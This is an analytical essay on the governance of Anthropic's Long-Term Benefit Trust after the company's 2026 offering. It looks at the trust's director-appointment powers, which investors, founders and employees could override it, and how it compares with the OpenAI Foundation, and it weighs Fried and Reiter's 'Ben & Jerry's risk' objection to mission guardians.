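Trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but it seems able to do so mainly through the directors it chooses, who can outvote the others.

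Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI. The company must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions. loops gives two examples from the charter as it stood before the offering: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares.

The earlier the trust receives such a notice, the more it can do. Suppose Anthropic planned to transfer a powerful model to another company and told the trust a month beforehand. The trustees could question their four directors, ask them to vote against the plan, and replace any who refused. With two days' notice, they could do little more than object. An ordinary product launch doesn't seem to count as a transfer requiring notice, so on the most common safety decisions the trust depends on advice and its directors' judgment.

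OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. Anthropic has announced no equivalent rule, so a director elected by its trust could lawfully vote against a safety-related delay because it would cost stockholders too much.

### Who can overrule the trust

The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Some commentators put the threshold at 85% of the stockholders' votes.

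That figure is unconfirmed. Gioino does not give a number, and loops found no stockholder override in the charter in force on October 7. Under that charter, stockholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several classes of stock agreed. loops concludes that any way of ending the trust without its consent must be in the trust's rules. The trust agreement, which Anthropic filed in October as Exhibit 99.1, would settle this.

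The offering probably changed who has enough votes to end the trust, whatever the exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the founders' Class F shares count toward it. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of the vote, so they can't end the trust without the founders. The founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

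An 85% vote would have been difficult without the founders even before they got the Class F share. Together they owned roughly 10% of Anthropic's stock. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic created own about a third, which carries no ordinary votes. The founders therefore had about 15% of the remaining stock, and nearly all the other shareholders with ordinary votes would have had to vote together.

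Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders get separate Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on what the filing's cover page calls "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these as specified protections.

This reading is plausible. The founders' 50.1% should not be enough to remove the trust's seats, because under Delaware law the board must first propose a change to the charter, and a class of stock can generally vote on a change that would harm it in particular. A special class of votes for employees would also be strange unless it decided something important. But the "certain limited matters" may not include ending the trust. The employees' vote could equally be meant to protect the trust by stopping the founders from changing the rules alone.

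If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used to bring Altman back in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could use that power only together with the founders, and Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a rival. Many of them may care more about safety than a typical investor does, but they also tend to own company stock, so an expensive delay would cost them money too.

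The filing also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who isn't committed to the mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow provisions about Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This is a weak substitute for the trust, because a PBC's directors have wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit.

### The trust compared with the OpenAI Foundation

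The trust and the Foundation both choose directors to hold a company to its mission, but they differ most in who makes that choice.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors it elects | All nine | Four of seven |
| Its members who also vote on the company's board | Nine of 11 | None |
| Its financial interest | A stake worth about $290 billion | None |
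| Its information | Most members attend the company's board meetings; it also has a right to staff and models | Advance notice of some actions, talks with leaders, and whatever its directors report |
| Who can remove its members or end its role | Mainly its own directors | Trustees, through yearly elections; possibly a large majority of stockholders, or founders with employees |

The trust is clearly better than OpenAI's structure at separating the people who judge a board decision from the people who made it. If the directors it chose approve a contract that harms the mission, the trustees can consider replacing them without having to judge their own decision. At OpenAI, most of the people judging the decision would have taken part in it.

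Anthropic's trustees also have less financial reason than OpenAI's Foundation to oppose a safety delay. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, or about $28 billion, each founder would lose about $400 million on paper, but the trustees would lose nothing. The same percentage loss at OpenAI would cost the Foundation nearly $6 billion. However, Anthropic's promise about equity covers the trustees and not the directors they elect. If those directors receive much of their pay in stock, they will have some of the profit motive that the trustees lack.

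On paper, the Foundation has better access to information than the trust, because it has a contractual right to borrow staff and examine models. It has barely used this right for oversight, but Anthropic has announced no similar right for the trust. The trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere and are one step further from the company than its directors are. The directors they choose could probably brief them, much as an investor director briefs a venture fund. But if a warning never reaches the board, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, it won't reach the trustees through those directors either.

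Limited Danish evidence suggests that sharing one or two directors works better than sharing none, which gives some reason to worry about the distance between Anthropic's trustees and its board. Anthropic could get much of the benefit of sharing by letting one trustee attend board meetings as a nonvoting observer, as Kolter does at OpenAI Group.

Removability is harder to compare because it can help or harm the mission. The Foundation's directors are difficult for anyone else to remove, which protects them when they make unpopular decisions but would also protect them if they stopped caring about the mission. State attorneys general can take the Foundation's directors to court, but they have no comparable written agreement with Anthropic. The main check on the trustees therefore comes from people inside the company or invested in it, who may object most when the trustees are doing their job.

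### Whether the trust has changed a decision

The trust uses its power to appoint directors. It chose Narasimhan in April 2026, and loops infers by elimination that it also chose Liddell. These two make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, so no founder or investor director has a vote there. The appointments have affected how Anthropic governs itself, but they don't show that the company has ever acted differently as a result.

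There is no public example of Anthropic's trust or its directors delaying a model, stopping a deal or overruling the founders. OpenAI has a slightly better record because its safety committee formally requested a delay twice. Those requests became public only through a lawsuit, though, and nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath. The trust may have changed decisions privately through its advice. Managers may also have dropped some plans because they expected the trust's directors to object, which would leave even less of a public record.

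Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees a place to describe such cases. The report, which Anthropic plans to publish every year, explains how the company measures progress toward its charter and ends with a commentary from the trust. The commentary is useful mainly if the trustees are willing to criticize the company. They could start by listing the major decisions they advised on and how often Anthropic followed their advice.

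The events of 2026 are mildly discouraging. From August until Stubbs arrived in October, the trust had only three of its five trustees, one of whom, Bernanke, had joined in July, and only three of its four directors. Anthropic was then preparing the largest change to its voting structure so far, which gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Good candidates may have been hard to find, since many people who know AI well work for competitors or invest in them. But a trust that expected to use its majority soon would have had a strong reason to fill the fourth director's seat faster.

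The final terms could be a sign that someone bargained on the trust's behalf. The founders' share expires when enough of them leave, but the trust's does not, and the trust kept all four of its seats. The founders may also simply have wanted these terms, because they had created the trust.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

The main objection to the trust is that people who answer to nobody may damage both the company and the mission. Fried and Reiter make this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Each company raises billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then lets people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter call these people self-appointed mission guardians and think the resulting tension may be unmanageable.

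The argument has two steps. First, guardians can impose very large losses on investors, and little stops them from going too far because they do not share those losses and are hard to dismiss. Second, investors and managers will fight back once the losses are large enough. They usually have more money and allies than the guardians, so the mission can end up worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

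Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company with guardians of this kind, Ben & Jerry's. Under its 2000 sale to Unilever, the company's independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades.

That ended in July 2021, when the directors refused, over Unilever's objections, to renew the Israeli licensee's contract. In Gioino's account, Unilever's stock then fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and the company lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value. States including Florida, Texas and New York sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. The company also faced lawsuits and pressure from activist investors, and its chief executive resigned.

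In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business, so the directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever. Ben & Jerry's chief executive lost his job during the wider dispute over the brand's politics, and its co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit.

The case supports the second step of the argument better than the first. Unilever's reversal left the directors further from their goal than before they acted. It's less clear how much money they cost investors, because many things can move a large company's stock over six months. The stock's fall in the first week is better evidence of that cost than the six-month total.

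Fried, who counts Altman's dismissal as a second example, does not think the 2025 restructuring solved the problem. He thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board that dismissed Altman. He expects the present directors to be cautious, but says a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable. He also sees an everyday drawback at Anthropic, where managers and investors may need the agreement of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

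### Replies to the objection

Fried considers Anthropic's model the better of the two because investors can end the trust. He calls this power a "kill switch" and expects trustees to hold back if investors strongly dislike their plans. He accepts most of the objection but argues that the kill switch limits the damage.

A trust that investors can end is not much use if it gives way whenever they complain, so the threshold for ending it matters a great deal. If a bare majority of investors could end the trust, it could hardly ever make an expensive decision. An 85% threshold would let it make one against the wishes of most investors, as long as a sizable minority was prepared to tolerate the cost.

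Another reply is that Fried and Reiter rely on very few cases. They discuss three companies, and Anthropic's arrangement is untested, so their evidence of failure comes from two. Even Ben & Jerry's is a less complete failure than it looks. Its independent directors had their powers for about 21 years before the crisis and may have protected the brand's mission many times without making the news.

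The industrial foundations of northern Europe also resemble mission guardians, because outside stockholders can't vote out their directors, but their companies have generally done well. Unlike Anthropic's trust, they normally own a large part of the company and often have a duty to keep it prosperous. Their record suggests that guardians who answer to nobody can behave sensibly for decades, though it is weaker evidence about guardians with no money at stake.

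Unilever could also bypass Ben & Jerry's directors more easily than investors could bypass Anthropic's. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, so it could grant the license itself and later dispose of the business. The trust elects the majority of Anthropic's top board, and no parent company above that board can reverse its decisions. This protection is limited, because Anthropic's employees and suppliers could still make a decision impractical to carry out, as Microsoft and the staff did at OpenAI.

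A loss to investors is not in itself a failure, which is another problem with the objection. People who bought Anthropic's stock could read on the front page of the prospectus that a trust chooses most of the board and that the directors must consider more than profit. They accepted that they might lose money, provided that the loss achieved something. Suppose the trust's directors delayed a model at a cost to stockholders of $20 billion, about 1.4% of the company's value, and this removed a 5% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm to other people. The delay would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. The numbers are invented, but they show why a decision that looks reckless to stockholders can be right for everyone else, a kind of choice that an ice cream company's directors will rarely face.

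None of these replies fully addresses the possibility that trustees will misjudge a danger and can't be corrected. Before the offering, Fried could argue that investors would correct them. Now investors would probably need the founders' help to do that, and the founders may be able to do it with the employees instead of the investors. The trust therefore has the most freedom when the founders agree with it or are divided. It is weaker when they are united against it, which is when an independent board majority would be most useful.
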